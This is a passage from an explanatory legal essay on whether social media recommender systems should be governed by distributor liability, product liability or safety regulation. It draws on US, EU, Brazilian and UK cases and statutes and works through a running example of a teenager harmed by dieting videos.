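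The Texas Supreme Court considered Thomas's view in 2021 but kept to the established reading. Thomas repeated his criticism in 2024, when the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear *Doe v. Snap, Inc.* Judge Paul Matey relied on the distributor distinction that year in *Anderson v. TikTok*, as did Judge Ryan Nelson in the Rohingya case in April 2026. But the U.S. Supreme Court has not adopted the distinction, and most lower courts still follow *Zeran*.

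### When knowledge was not enough

Even if Thomas's reading prevailed, plaintiffs would still have to prove a tort. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case about the Islamic State attack in Istanbul, Thomas wrote the Supreme Court's unanimous opinion, which considered what a platform has to know and do before it is liable for helping someone else commit a wrong.

A gunman had killed 39 people in a nightclub in 2017, and the family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a provision that covers anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance". Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) includes the Court's official summary. The plaintiffs had to show that:

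- someone had committed a wrongful act;
- the companies were generally aware of playing a part in illegal activity;
- the companies had knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

The Court accepted that the complaint met the first two requirements. The parties disputed the third, under which a weaker showing of knowledge requires a stronger showing of assistance, and vice versa. The companies had to have taken part in the attack consciously and culpably, in a way that would help it succeed, so knowing that Islamic State used their services was not enough. The family did not allege that the attackers had planned the attack on the platforms or that the companies had given Islamic State any special treatment.

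The family in *Twitter v. Taamneh* argued that recommending Islamic State's videos went beyond passive help. Justice Thomas disagreed, calling the algorithms part of the platforms' infrastructure. They appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content" and matched any material with any user who was likely to view it (quoted in First Amendment Encyclopedia, *Twitter v. Taamneh*). That left the platforms' failure to remove Islamic State's accounts, and the plaintiffs had identified no duty to remove them. Thomas worried that a looser rule would make ordinary merchants and mail carriers liable (quoted in Truth on the Market, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, 2023).

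Some scholars dispute that ranking is passive, for example in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?*. They have a point about how much ranking helps, because a system that finds the people most likely to watch a recruitment video does more for the recruiter than a telephone line does, even if it does as much for people who post cooking or football videos. Treating all content alike is better evidence of the company's state of mind than of how much help it gave, since it suggests that nobody there was trying to help Islamic State.

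The ruling also leaves room for other claims. It rested on the allegations in one complaint, and a concurring justice noted that different allegations and records could lead to different results (Howe, 2023, *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*). The bookseller's rule also requires less proof than the rule on aiding and abetting, because a shop that knowingly sells a libel is liable under section 581 even if the owner does not want to harm anyone's reputation.

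### The rule in Europe and Brazil

In the European Union, a platform is exempt from liability for material it stores for users if it does not know the material is illegal and, where someone is claiming damages, is not aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it finds out, it must quickly remove the material or block access to keep the exemption. The rule dates from the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 and now appears in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, as Heuking's *CJEU denies hosting safe harbour for GDPR infringements* (2026) notes. Member states may not require platforms to monitor everything they store.

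A platform also loses the exemption if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. That phrase could easily describe a recommender system. In *Youtube* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on lawsuits against YouTube and the file-hosting company Cyando over users' copyright infringements. It held that recommending videos based on users' profiles or preferences does not show that a platform has specific knowledge of illegal material, and neither does a general awareness that some users infringe copyright.

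The judges also held that a platform does not take on an active role merely by using software to look for infringements. Otherwise the law would penalise the companies that tried hardest to find them, as the Prodigy ruling had done in America. But unlike section 230, the European rule leaves a platform liable if it finds something illegal and does nothing.

The judgment does not treat every recommender system as neutral. The judges noted that YouTube's recommendations were not intended to promote illegal sharing, and a platform that helped select illegal content or knowingly promoted it would be in a different position. The judgment did not interpret the separate copyright regime that has since come into force, so its account of hosting now matters more for other kinds of illegal material than for copyright infringement.

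In December 2025 the same court made a large exception for personal data. An anonymous user of Publi24, a Romanian classified-advertising site, had posted an advertisement falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services. The site's operator, Russmedia, removed it after notice, as its duty required, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that Russmedia shared responsibility for the woman's data with the user who posted the advertisement, and that the hosting exemption could not reduce its duties under data protection law (Korpisaari, *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*, 2026). Before publication, such an operator must identify advertisements containing sensitive data, then check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent (CJEU press release, *Domstolens dom i sag C-492/23*, 2025).

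That goes well beyond a bookseller's duty. Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment extends. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) quotes Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer now at Stanford, suggesting that the court might have "casually dismantled 80% of the DSA", the Digital Services Act. Others read the judgment as covering only online marketplaces, or only harmful sexual material. VISCHER's *ECJ Russmedia ruling* (2025) says that talk of the hosting exemption ending comes from a misunderstanding. The narrow readings fit the facts better, but the court's reasoning about data protection is not obviously limited to marketplaces. A libel about an identifiable person usually contains personal data, so under a broad reading the knowledge rule would seldom apply to libel.

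Brazil has moved towards the distributor model. Under a 2014 law, the Marco Civil da Internet, platforms were generally liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order. On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court held this rule partly unconstitutional and set out rules to apply until Congress legislates. For most unlawful content, a platform can now be liable if it fails to act after the injured person notifies it. Claims based on crimes against honour, such as defamation, still require a court order.

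The Brazilian judges went further for paid advertisements, paid boosts of posts, and material spread by artificial networks such as bots, presuming the platform liable even without notice unless it proves that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time. The presumption for paid promotion fits easily into a knowledge rule, because a platform that sells extra reach for a post has a chance to look at it first. The presumption does not cover a post that software ranks highly in an ordinary personalised feed because it predicts that someone will watch it.

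### A different window for each passer-by

A bookseller arranges one window for everyone who passes, whereas a personalised feed selects and orders items for each user based on that user's past activity. A platform that runs such a feed may have trouble claiming that it "only delivers or transmits" content, as section 581 requires. Without that exception, section 578 would make the platform as liable as the original publisher, at least where section 230 did not apply.

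Defenders of the bookshop analogy can reply that bookshops have always recommended books. An assistant who recommends a book may not have read it, and a shop that bases its recommendations on what similar customers bought does not thereby learn whether a book contains a libel. The European judges reasoned similarly about YouTube. If the rule is meant to avoid punishing people for what they could not have known, personalisation alone is not a reason to abandon it.

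A more serious weakness of the analogy is that the company learns a lot about the reader through personalisation, and the bookseller's rule doesn't take this into account. Liability under Section 581 depends on what a distributor knows about the book. A shopkeeper who sees the same thin child buy a dieting book every afternoon has learned something important about the child, but nothing that makes any of the books unlawful.

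Platforms also know more about the content than booksellers do, because many run software that rates posts for hate speech, nudity or violence. Suppose the software gives a post a 90% chance of being illegal and nobody looks at it. Brennan's opinion would let a court infer knowledge from circumstances, and the company's own rating would be strong evidence. But if courts inferred knowledge from low ratings too, the company would be liable for millions of posts that might be legal, and it could protect itself by switching the software off. The European court's ruling on detection software only partly reduces that incentive, because a company that actually discovers illegal content must still act.

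### Complaints meant to silence lawful speech

Wilkinson warned that liability after notice would give people a "no-cost means" of creating lawsuits. A restaurant owner who dislikes a truthful review can report it as libel. The platform earns almost nothing from the review and defending it could cost thousands, so removing it makes business sense. The reviewer may never learn why it disappeared, and the diners who would have read it have no reason to complain.

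A few dishonest people are enough to cause this, because a politician, a company or a group of organised supporters can send complaints in bulk, and the platform has to decide each one without knowing the facts. The Verfassungsblog article points out that platforms, rather than courts, settle the great majority of disputes about online speech. Their lawyers' view of the risk therefore matters more than what a judge would have decided.

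Lawmakers can make notices harder to abuse. The European court requires a copyright notice to contain enough information for the platform to see that the material is illegal "without a detailed legal examination", so a vague or unsupported complaint may not establish that the platform knew about illegal material. American copyright law makes people liable for knowingly false notices and lets uploaders contest removals. The Brazilian court kept judges involved in defamation disputes, where a platform is least able to tell who is right.

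These safeguards reduce the danger most when a reader can tell from the post alone that it is illegal. They help less with the restaurant review, which reads the same whether or not the food poisoning happened. Requiring a court order would protect the reviewer, but Zeran would then have kept getting calls until a judge could hear his case. The case for the distributor model is therefore strongest for material that a stranger can recognise as unlawful and that does damage quickly.

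### What the app would have to know about the dieting clips

In the running case, the family would benefit from this model only if at least one clip was unlawful. Suppose a clip praising starvation broke a law against encouraging self-harm, and another user had reported it with a link. If the company left the clip up and kept recommending it, the family could argue that the company knew what it was distributing. They would still have to show that the clip contributed to the illness after it was reported.

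A doctor's warning letter would give the company reason to know only if it identified that clip and explained what was wrong with it. A letter reporting that several teenage patients had feeds full of fasting videos would give the company more information about the danger but have less legal effect, because it would name no clip and the clips it described might all be lawful. A European court would probably class it as general awareness. An American court following *Taamneh* would look for a wrongful act that the app had assisted, and might not find one.

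The Brazilian rules come closer to covering a pattern. They require platforms to prevent the mass circulation of certain serious illegal content, including material that encourages suicide or self-harm, and a platform can be liable for a systemic failure to do so. The family would still need to show that the clips fall under one of the listed crimes, which would be difficult for recipes and ordinary dieting advice.

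A court could extend the distributor rule to patterns of recommendation, so that a company would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its app's feed was sending a kind of material to users likely to be injured by it. The company has the evidence to recognise such a pattern, since it holds the teenager's age and viewing history and can compare thousands of similar users. Facebook's models of posts that were "bad for the world" show that a company can learn about a category of content without anyone reporting a post.

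But that extension would turn the claim into one for negligence. The company would be at fault for how it treated a user it knew to be vulnerable, even though every item it supplied was lawful, as a bartender is at fault for serving someone who is visibly drunk. The warning would be evidence of what a careful company would have done. The claim would also need a duty to investigate, which section 581 does not impose. Otherwise an app that had never studied its teenage users would be at less risk of liability than one that had.

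The software vendor would face little risk of liability because its engineers would not have known about any particular clip. This would be true even if they had seen in testing that the model tended to move from recommending clips about dieting to recommending clips about starvation.

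## The case for treating recommender systems as products

Supporters of the product model want courts to judge the system that a company built, much as they would a car or a power tool, regardless of what any one post says. Suppose the vendor's engineers in the running case had seen their model drift towards recommending starvation clips in testing. That could be the family's best evidence under product law, but they could make little use of it under the distributor rule.

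Morgan Mitruka, a researcher at the California Constitution Center, argues in SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* that a company should pay when the design of its feed injures someone. Teams of specialists design the feed's features, test them against data on users' behaviour and distribute them through app stores. The company controls the software and keeps refining it to hold people's attention. Users see only the results, so they can't inspect the ranking system or judge its risks. In Mitruka's view, the company is therefore best placed to make the design safer.

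Judges created modern product liability on similar reasoning. Once factories and wholesalers had replaced local craftsmen, injured consumers had two ways to sue, and both often failed. A warranty claim required a contract with the manufacturer, which people who bought from a shop did not have. A negligence claim required proof of a careless act in a complicated production process. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued in a separate opinion that manufacturers should pay for injuries from defective products even if nobody had been careless, because they could guard against the hazards and insure against the cost. The court adopted this view in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), in an opinion by Traynor.

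Mitruka thinks social media companies can easily bear that cost, and cites an estimate that the large platforms earned $11 billion in advertising revenue from American minors in 2022.

### Two tests for a defective design

A plaintiff in California can try to prove a design defect in either of two ways. One is the consumer-expectations test, under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Mitruka compares a teenager on social media to a patient who takes a prescribed drug as directed and does not expect to become addicted. But expectations change. The more often newspapers report that feeds are hard to put down, the harder it becomes to argue that ordinary users expected otherwise, even if the feeds are as harmful as before.

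The risk-utility test, which California courts call the risk-benefit test, compares a design's dangers with its benefits. Jurors consider whether a safer alternative was feasible and what its cost and disadvantages would have been. In a large group of lawsuits by minors and their parents against Meta, Snap, Google and TikTok's owner, the complaint listed 22 alternatives, according to Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023). They included robust age checks, limits on session length, blocks at certain times of day or night, and a feed that ends.

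An example with invented numbers shows how the test works. The video app in the running case autoplays clips all night. An alternative design would turn off autoplay for minors at night, which would cost the company $2 per young user per year in engineering and lost advertising. Each year, the change would spare 1 in 20,000 young users an injury costing $100,000.

harm avoided per user = 1/20,000 × $100,000 = $5 a year

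If spending $2 million would prevent 50 injuries costing $5 million among a million young users, the company's existing design is defective.

But the calculation also has to include the value of what users would lose under the alternative. Some fall asleep to music or watch language lessons at midnight, and some will miss things they would have enjoyed because they do not bother to press play.

| Value of lost content per user | Total cost of the change | Harm avoided | Is the existing design defective? |
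|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2 | $5 | Yes |
| $1 | $3 | $5 | Yes |
| $3 | $5 | $5 | Evenly balanced |
| $4 | $6 | $5 | No |

The answer changes if the lost content is worth more than $3 a year to the average young user, which is less than a cent a day. It also depends on the estimate of harm. If half of the injured teenagers would have pressed play themselves and become ill anyway, the change prevents only $2.50 of harm per user, and the existing design is justified if the lost content is worth more than 50 cents.

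A real court would struggle to estimate any of these numbers, especially the value of the content, because the clips are free to teenagers and so have no price to start from. But jurors do not need an exact figure. The test's main advantage is that it makes the two sides argue about one specific change instead of about whether social media is good for children.

A product can also be defective because its maker did not warn people of a danger. The plaintiff argues that the maker knew or should have known of the danger, that users would not recognise it, and that a proper warning would have prevented the injury. A warning costs far less than a new design, so a company has little excuse for omitting one. But the family in the running case would have to show that the teenager, or a parent, would have acted on a warning. New York now requires warning labels on platforms that use addictive feeds,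 autoplay or infinite scroll, as the New York State Attorney General (2026) noted in a brief to the state's highest court.

### Aeronautical charts and a mushroom guide

All of these claims require the feed to be a product. Most courts start from section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the American Law Institute's summary of product law. It defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things can qualify if people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way, and electricity is the standard example. In 1985 a California appeals court allowed a strict liability claim that electricity itself was defective, brought by a woman who was badly hurt when a 7,000-volt surge entered her home. Services are not products, even when a business sells them.

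Several courts have applied product law to information in cases about the charts that pilots use to land. The Ninth Circuit did so in *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), applying Nevada law. In *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985), a plane had crashed, and the chart on sale at the time omitted the highest land near the airport. The trial judge thought strict liability applied only to inherently dangerous things, such as explosives. The appeals court disagreed, because a landing chart that omits a mountain can be just as deadly. The danger came entirely from what was printed on the chart, so these cases are useful for arguing that software is a product.

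The leading case on the other side is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). In 1988, two enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, which had bought copies from a British publisher and distributed them in America without writing or editing the text. Judge Joseph Sneed ruled for Putnam. He distinguished a book's physical material, which may be a product, from its ideas and expression, which are not. He reasoned that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from sharing them, and asked who would then write about how to cut trees or keep bees.

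The plaintiffs argued that the mushroom guide was like a landing chart, since both describe natural features to people doing something dangerous. Sneed replied that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whose maker can be liable if it malfunctions and leads its owner over a cliff. He thought the guide was more like a book on how to use a compass. He suggested that software might be treated like the compass if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". The case did not involve software, so this remark does not bind later courts.

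A recommender system has something in common with both. Nobody reads its scoring formula for ideas, so the formula resembles the compass, a technical tool. But the formula selects other people's ideas, and a platform that could be strictly liable for that selection might drop lawful subjects for the reason Sneed gave. His remark about software also helps plaintiffs less than it appears to. A feed that keeps a teenager watching has produced the result its engineers intended, so plaintiffs have to argue that the design itself was dangerous.

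The clips themselves, like the mushroom guide, are clearly not products. Sneed cited a Pennsylvania case in which a reader of the *Last Chance Diet* book died of complications from the diet, and the court held that the book was not a product. The family in the running case would therefore lose a product claim about the content of any clip.

Sneed also refused to make Putnam warn readers that the guide might be incomplete, because Putnam could not know what to warn about without investigating the text. This reasoning does not fit a warning about ranking. A company needs to study how its software behaves across many users to tell parents that a feed tends to move towards more extreme material, but it does not need to check whether each post is accurate.

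### Lemmon v. Snap

The case that brought product law into disputes over social media concerned a Snapchat camera feature. On 28 May 2017, Jason Davis, 17, was driving Hunter Morby, 17, and Landen Brown, 20, in Walworth County, Wisconsin. The car reached 123 miles an hour, then ran off the road at about 113 and hit a tree. All three died. Shortly before the crash, Brown had used Snapchat's Speed Filter, which showed the user's speed on a photo or video.

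Morby's and Brown's parents sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, for negligent design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), Judge Kim McLane Wardlaw took their allegations as true. The parents alleged that Snapchat gave users trophies and other rewards without telling them how to earn them, and that many users suspected that recording a speed of 100 miles an hour would earn one. They alleged that Snap knew or should have known this from news articles, an online petition, at least three earlier accidents and another lawsuit. Snap had warned people not to use the filter while driving, but the parents alleged that the warnings did not work and that Snap should have restricted the feature.

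The trial judge dismissed the suit under section 230, and the Ninth Circuit reversed. Wardlaw reasoned that the parents were accusing Snap of breaching a manufacturer's duty not to design unreasonably dangerous products. Someone who only reviews and publishes other people's material generally has no such duty. Snap could have met the manufacturer's duty without changing anything its users posted, so the parents were not treating Snap as a publisher. Their claim also did not depend on information from someone else, because Snap itself had made the filter and the rewards.

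Snap objected that the filter mattered only because users could send their speed to friends. Wardlaw agreed that publishing is a cause of nearly everything Snap does, but held that this did not make every claim against the company a publishing claim. Snap also relied on *Dyroff*, the heroin case, in which the Ninth Circuit had held that a website's tools are not content. Wardlaw replied that if the filter was not content, the parents' claim involved no content, and section 230 did not apply.

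Wardlaw sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the filter had caused the crash. The court also did not need to decide whether Snapchat was a product for the purposes of strict liability, because the parents had sued for negligent design. In a footnote that is important for feeds, the court said the parents could not have blamed Snap for showing the boys other users' videos of dangerous driving, even if those videos had encouraged them to speed. Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, thought section 230 probably still applied whenever an alleged design defect leads to harmful content from other users, which would cover most lawsuits.

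That footnote largely explains why a speed filter is an easier case than a feed. The danger was the speeding, and the parents' complaint conceded that "no one is harmed by the post". The family in the running case cannot say this about clips that praise starvation. Snap could also have disabled the filter in a moving car and left its users free to post and see whatever they liked. The video app could stop its feed from drifting towards clips about starvation only by changing which clips the teenager saw. A claim about the feed therefore looks much more like the one the footnote rules out.

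Night-time autoplay falls between the two. The company wrote it and can remove it without taking down or reordering any clips. Some of the harm, such as lost sleep, may be the same whatever is playing. But if the family blames autoplay for the eating disorder, they will probably have to discuss the clips it played.

### Negligence without a product

In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court ruled on whether the minors' lawsuits could proceed. They alleged that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had caused addiction, depression, self-harm and eating disorders. Kuhl dismissed all four product claims, which were for defective design and failure to warn, each brought under both strict liability and negligence. But she allowed a separate claim for ordinary negligence against all the companies, and a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed the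 risks.

Kuhl thought product law was made to help people who had no direct dealings with the manufacturer and could not show what had gone wrong in the factory. Social media users deal directly with the companies, and these plaintiffs alleged that the companies had built the harmful features on purpose, so Kuhl saw no need for a rule that imposes liability regardless of fault. Kuhl also distinguished the chart cases, because every pilot who used a faulty chart would meet the same error, while a feed adapts to each person.

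Kuhl's second objection was that product law fits social media poorly, because neither test for a defect works without a fixed product that has a known purpose. People expect a lawnmower to cut grass. But a grandmother may use social media to see pictures of her grandchildren, a business to find customers and a child to watch puppies. Their expectations differ, and so do the benefits that a jury would have to weigh.

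In the worked example, this objection applies to the value of lost content, which might be $10 a year for one teenager and nothing for another. That variation makes the test harder to apply, but not impossible. People also use vans for very different purposes, and a jury can still consider whether a van's brakes should have been better. The objection is stronger against a claim that the whole platform is defective, because the jury then has to weigh everything users get from it.

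Mitruka replies that Kuhl confused the product with its output. A hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture, and the code behind a feed is the same for everyone even though the posts differ. The comparison is imperfect because a hammer does not adapt to its user, as a feed does. It works well for autoplay, which does the same thing on every phone, but less well for a sequence of clips that the software arranged for one person, using weights the company may since have changed.

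Kuhl based the negligence claim on a general rule of California law that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care in managing their property. She relied on a recent case in which a pedestrian tripped over a rental scooter. An appeals court held that the rental company owed the pedestrian a duty of care, partly because its app let it see where its scooters were. Kuhl reasoned that social media companies likewise have a duty not to harm users in how they design and run their platforms. According to The Star's *Kids suing social media over addiction find a win amid losses* (2023), she pointed to the "obvious inequality" between "unsophisticated minors" and companies with total control over their platforms. She also held that neither section 230 nor the First Amendment blocked the claim.

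### What a plaintiff loses and keeps

Having to rely on negligence hurts a plaintiff most when the company was careful. Suppose the video app's engineers had tested the feed thoroughly before release and found no sign that it drifted towards starvation clips. The family would probably lose a negligence claim, because the engineers had done what a careful company would do, but under strict liability they could still win by showing that the design was more dangerous than it was useful. A plaintiff limited to negligence also loses the established tests for a defect and has a harder time suing a vendor who never dealt with the teenager.

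The failure-to-warn claim is also less secure. Kuhl dismissed it because the plaintiffs pleaded it as a product claim, but left open whether they could bring it in another form. They then tried a "non product" version, which the companies also asked the court to dismiss, according to the court's later *Ruling on Defendants Demurrer to Claims for Sex Age Discrimination*.

But the plaintiff can still rely on the duty of care, and so can still make much of the argument about design. The family could tell a jury that a careful company would have spent $2 to avoid $5 of harm, but they would also have to show that the company knew, or should have known, enough about the risk to make that comparison at the time. Internal research and the doctor's warning letter therefore become central to the case. Since many allegations against social media companies are about what they knew, this requirement may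 burden plaintiffs less than it seems. Mitruka goes too far in claiming that companies would have no incentive to make their platforms less addictive without strict liability. The Los Angeles jury that found against Meta and YouTube in March 2026 did so on negligence alone.

### Product or service

Other American judges have disagreed with Kuhl, and with each other. A federal judge in California hearing a parallel group of lawsuits ruled a month later that courts should decide the question feature by feature. In *Neville v. Snap*, about teenagers who died after buying fentanyl from people they met on Snapchat, another Los Angeles judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and refused to dismiss the product claims at that stage. A third California judge found Facebook "more akin to a service". Courts have also split over Uber's app. The European Union has largely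 avoided this dispute by listing software as a product in its new Product Liability Directive.

The fullest recent argument for treating recommender systems as products is the brief that Letitia James, New York's Attorney General, filed on 30 July 2026 in *Patterson v. Meta*, the case about the Buffalo mass shooting. James relied on a 2019 decision in which New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, declined to set a fixed definition of a product. Under that decision, judges begin with section 19 and then consider who should fairly bear the risk. They ask how much control the defendant had over the design and whether the defendant was better able than the user to know of the dangers and warn about them. They can also consider the public interest in health, who profited from the risk, and how unequal the parties' bargaining power was.

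James argued that all these factors count against the platforms. The companies design the features, profit from them and hold the research on their effects. Young users cannot bargain for a safer version, and she said they can't easily leave because the features have addicted them. In case New York law requires a physical equivalent, she compared an endless feed to a slot machine, since both give rewards at unpredictable intervals, and push notifications to a pager. She added that televisions and radios are products even though people use them to receive speech.

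The companies replied that they provide online services. In their brief, as quoted by New York State Attorney General Letitia James, they said they offer "a distinct mix of intangible speech to every user". They argued that ideas and expression are not products, as Sneed had held, and that a feed that differs for each user is not standardised enough for strict liability. James answered that autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications are the same for everyone, and that the plaintiffs were challenging those features, not the posts.

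Some of her comparisons work better than others. A television is a product, but that is little evidence that a programme schedule is one, and a recommender system does the scheduler's job. A slot machine is a closer comparison, although it pays out money, while a feed's rewards are other people's posts. Her argument is most convincing for features that work the same way whatever the content is.

The service argument has a similar weakness. Courts exempted services from strict liability because a professional usually deals with the client in person and adapts the work to the client's needs, so the client can judge whether the professional was careful. A teenager has no such relationship with the people who set a feed's weights, although an account used every day for years looks more like a service than a purchase. As Mitruka points out, the companies have replaced a professional's individual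 judgement with software that they supply to hundreds of millions of people at once.

The New York Court of Appeals had listed the product question for argument in September (*Case Issue Statements*, 2026). On 23 November it dismissed the case by four votes to three without settling that question (Peltz, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, 2026). For Meta, Google and Reddit, the majority reasoned that the shooting was not a foreseeable enough result of how the companies had designed their platforms.

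Even so, the separate opinions support the product model more than the result does. Judge Caitlin Halligan voted with the majority but agreed with the three dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged that the companies "tortiously designed addictive products" (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). The majority also limited its decision to cases in which addictive features had allegedly harmed the attacker rather than the plaintiffs. In the running case, the feed allegedly harmed the teenager directly as a user, so a New York court could still treat that feed as a product.

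## The case for safety rules modelled on buildings

A product claim begins after someone is injured, and that person must show that the product's design caused the injury. Building law, by contrast, applies most of its checks before anyone moves in. In a typical American city, the council adopts a code, usually based on model codes from the International Code Council, a standards body. A developer submits plans signed by a licensed architect or engineer, and officials issue a permit if the plans meet the code. Inspectors visit during construction, and nobody may occupy the building until an official approves it.

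An inspector who finds a blocked fire exit can order the owner to clear it without waiting for a fire or proving that anyone would have died. But the order doesn't compensate people who have already been hurt, so the law also lets them sue. If an electrician wires a house less carefully than a competent colleague would, the electrician may be liable for the resulting losses. United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2023) complained that people who work in computer security face no similar expectation.

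Visitors can also sue whoever controls the premises. In England and Wales, the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 requires an occupier to take reasonable care that visitors are reasonably safe while doing what they came to do. 1 Chancery Lane (2021) calls this rule "persuasively simple" but warns that the case law on it is extremely complex.

### Fire exits for software

Christopher Wylie, a data scientist, revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook users' data. In late 2018 he called for a statutory code of conduct for data scientists and software engineers, pointing out that architects can't leave out fire exits on a whim. In his 2019 memoir, he called for a building code for the internet and professional duties that engineers would owe to the public as well as to their employers.

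The law requires theatres to have exits, even though anyone can decide not to go to one. Wylie's argument for safety rules therefore doesn't depend on his claim that people cannot realistically give up social media, just as they cannot give up water, electricity or roads.

Wylie then joined the steering committee for a report by the Forum on Information and Democracy, which Reporters Without Borders and ten other organisations had founded. The report, *Working Group on Infodemics Policy Framework* (2020), recommended a Digital Standards Enforcement Agency to enforce safety and quality standards for software engineering. The agency was one of 12 main recommendations among 250 proposals, according to Rappler's *Experts cite structural solutions online information chaos*. (Rappler's chief executive, Maria Ressa, co-chaired the committee.) DataEthics' *250 recommendations on how end infodemics*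 listed the "statutory building code" among the core proposals, under a heading criticising the fact that kitchen appliances are more heavily regulated than technology. But the Forum offered only to study how the agency might work, so the idea was still far from a draft law.

Engineering researchers David Broniatowski and Joseph Simons proposed that technical experts write the safety standards, as they do for the International Code Council's building codes. George Washington University's *Engineering a Safer Digital Future* quotes their argument that courts and public agencies already know how to use such standards.

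### Woods and Perrin's duty of care

The proposal that became law, in altered form, came from Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant who had helped create Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. *A proposal for harm reduction in social media* (Woods, 2018) suggested three British statutes as models, covering occupiers' liability, workplace safety and environmental protection.

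In *Online harm reduction*, Woods and Perrin (2019) argued that a social media company has created a public space and should be responsible for it as a property owner would be. They modelled enforcement mainly on the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Under that Act, employers assess their own risks and take reasonable precautions, and inspectors can order improvements, prohibit a dangerous activity or prosecute. Only the most hazardous sites have detailed rules. Woods and Perrin thought this flexibility suited companies that change their software almost continuously.

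Their procedure for reducing a harm came from pollution control. The regulator chooses a test for the harm, and the company runs it, spends money on reducing the harm, and runs the test again. Suppose 8% of a video app's teenage users say in a survey that their feeds push extreme dieting at them. The company changes its recommender's weights, and the share falls to 5% in the next survey. If it had stayed at 8%, the regulator could have demanded more changes or imposed a fine.

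Woods and Perrin wrote that because the regulator would judge the whole system, "the issue of causation in the instance of a particular individual falls away". This is the model's biggest advantage over a lawsuit. The regulator would still need some reason to think a design was harmful, but Woods and Perrin would let it act on good evidence that fell short of proof, under the precautionary principle.

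The trade-off was that individuals could neither sue for a breach of the duty nor complain to the regulator, although approved organisations could file a "super-complaint". A House of Commons committee had imagined a stronger system in which injured people might also bring proceedings. The Carnegie UK Trust, the charity that published Woods and Perrin's work, quoted that passage in a submission.

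Graham Smith, a lawyer who writes about internet regulation, thought the comparison with premises was poor. An occupier's duty covers physical injury and damage to property, and a theme park owner has no duty to check what visitors say to each other. Smith (2018), in *Take care with that social media duty of care*, found that courts hold occupiers responsible only in narrow circumstances when one visitor hurts another. Reading Football Club was liable to a policeman after visiting fans broke concrete off its crumbling terraces and threw it, because fans had done the same at the ground less than four months earlier. A members' bar was not liable when one guest stabbed two others without warning. Woods and Perrin, by contrast, wanted their duty to cover emotional distress short of psychiatric illness and even harm to democracy.

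Smith is right about the existing law, and Woods and Perrin largely agree with him, which is why they asked for a statute. His warning that a vague duty would lead companies to suppress lawful speech is harder to answer. But his examples are about what visitors do to each other, whereas a recommender system belongs to the company, the equivalent of the occupier. The terraces at Reading resemble a feed more than he allows, because the concrete the fans threw came from the club's neglected structure. The comparison fails for the injury itself, because most people who see a clip about fasting come to no harm, whereas a lump of concrete hurts anyone it hits.

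### What became law

The British government adopted the duty-of-care approach in a 2019 white paper and kept it at the core of its Online Safety Bill, according to the Carnegie UK Trust. A House of Lords committee had also concluded that the design of services might matter more than the content people complained about. Its report, *Regulating in a digital world*, quotes the law professor Christopher Marsden, who told the committee that regulators had to persuade companies "to change the way they engineer their software".

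The Online Safety Act 2023 divided the general duty into more specific ones. A company must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, content harmful to them. It must consider its algorithms in both assessments and then take proportionate steps to reduce the risks. Ofcom's code for protecting children, in force since July 2025, recommends that riskier services keep pornography and material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's recommended feeds.

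The European Union's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess each year the "systemic risks" that arise from their design, including their recommender systems. These risks include harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires reasonable and effective measures against those risks, such as changing the recommender system. Article 38 requires at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user. Articles 34 and 35 resemble workplace safety law, because the company must identify the dangers itself. Article 38 is more like a building rule requiring a second staircase, because anyone can check that the option exists. Users still have to choose it.

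| | UK Online Safety Act | EU Digital Services Act, largest platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Ofcom | The European Commission, with yearly independent audits that the platform pays for |
| Largest fine | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Can an injured user sue for a breach? | The Act creates no express right | Yes, under Article 54, in line with EU and national law |

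Article 54 helps users less than it appears to, because those seeking compensation still have to prove that the breach caused their loss. Woods and Perrin removed this difficulty only for the regulator.

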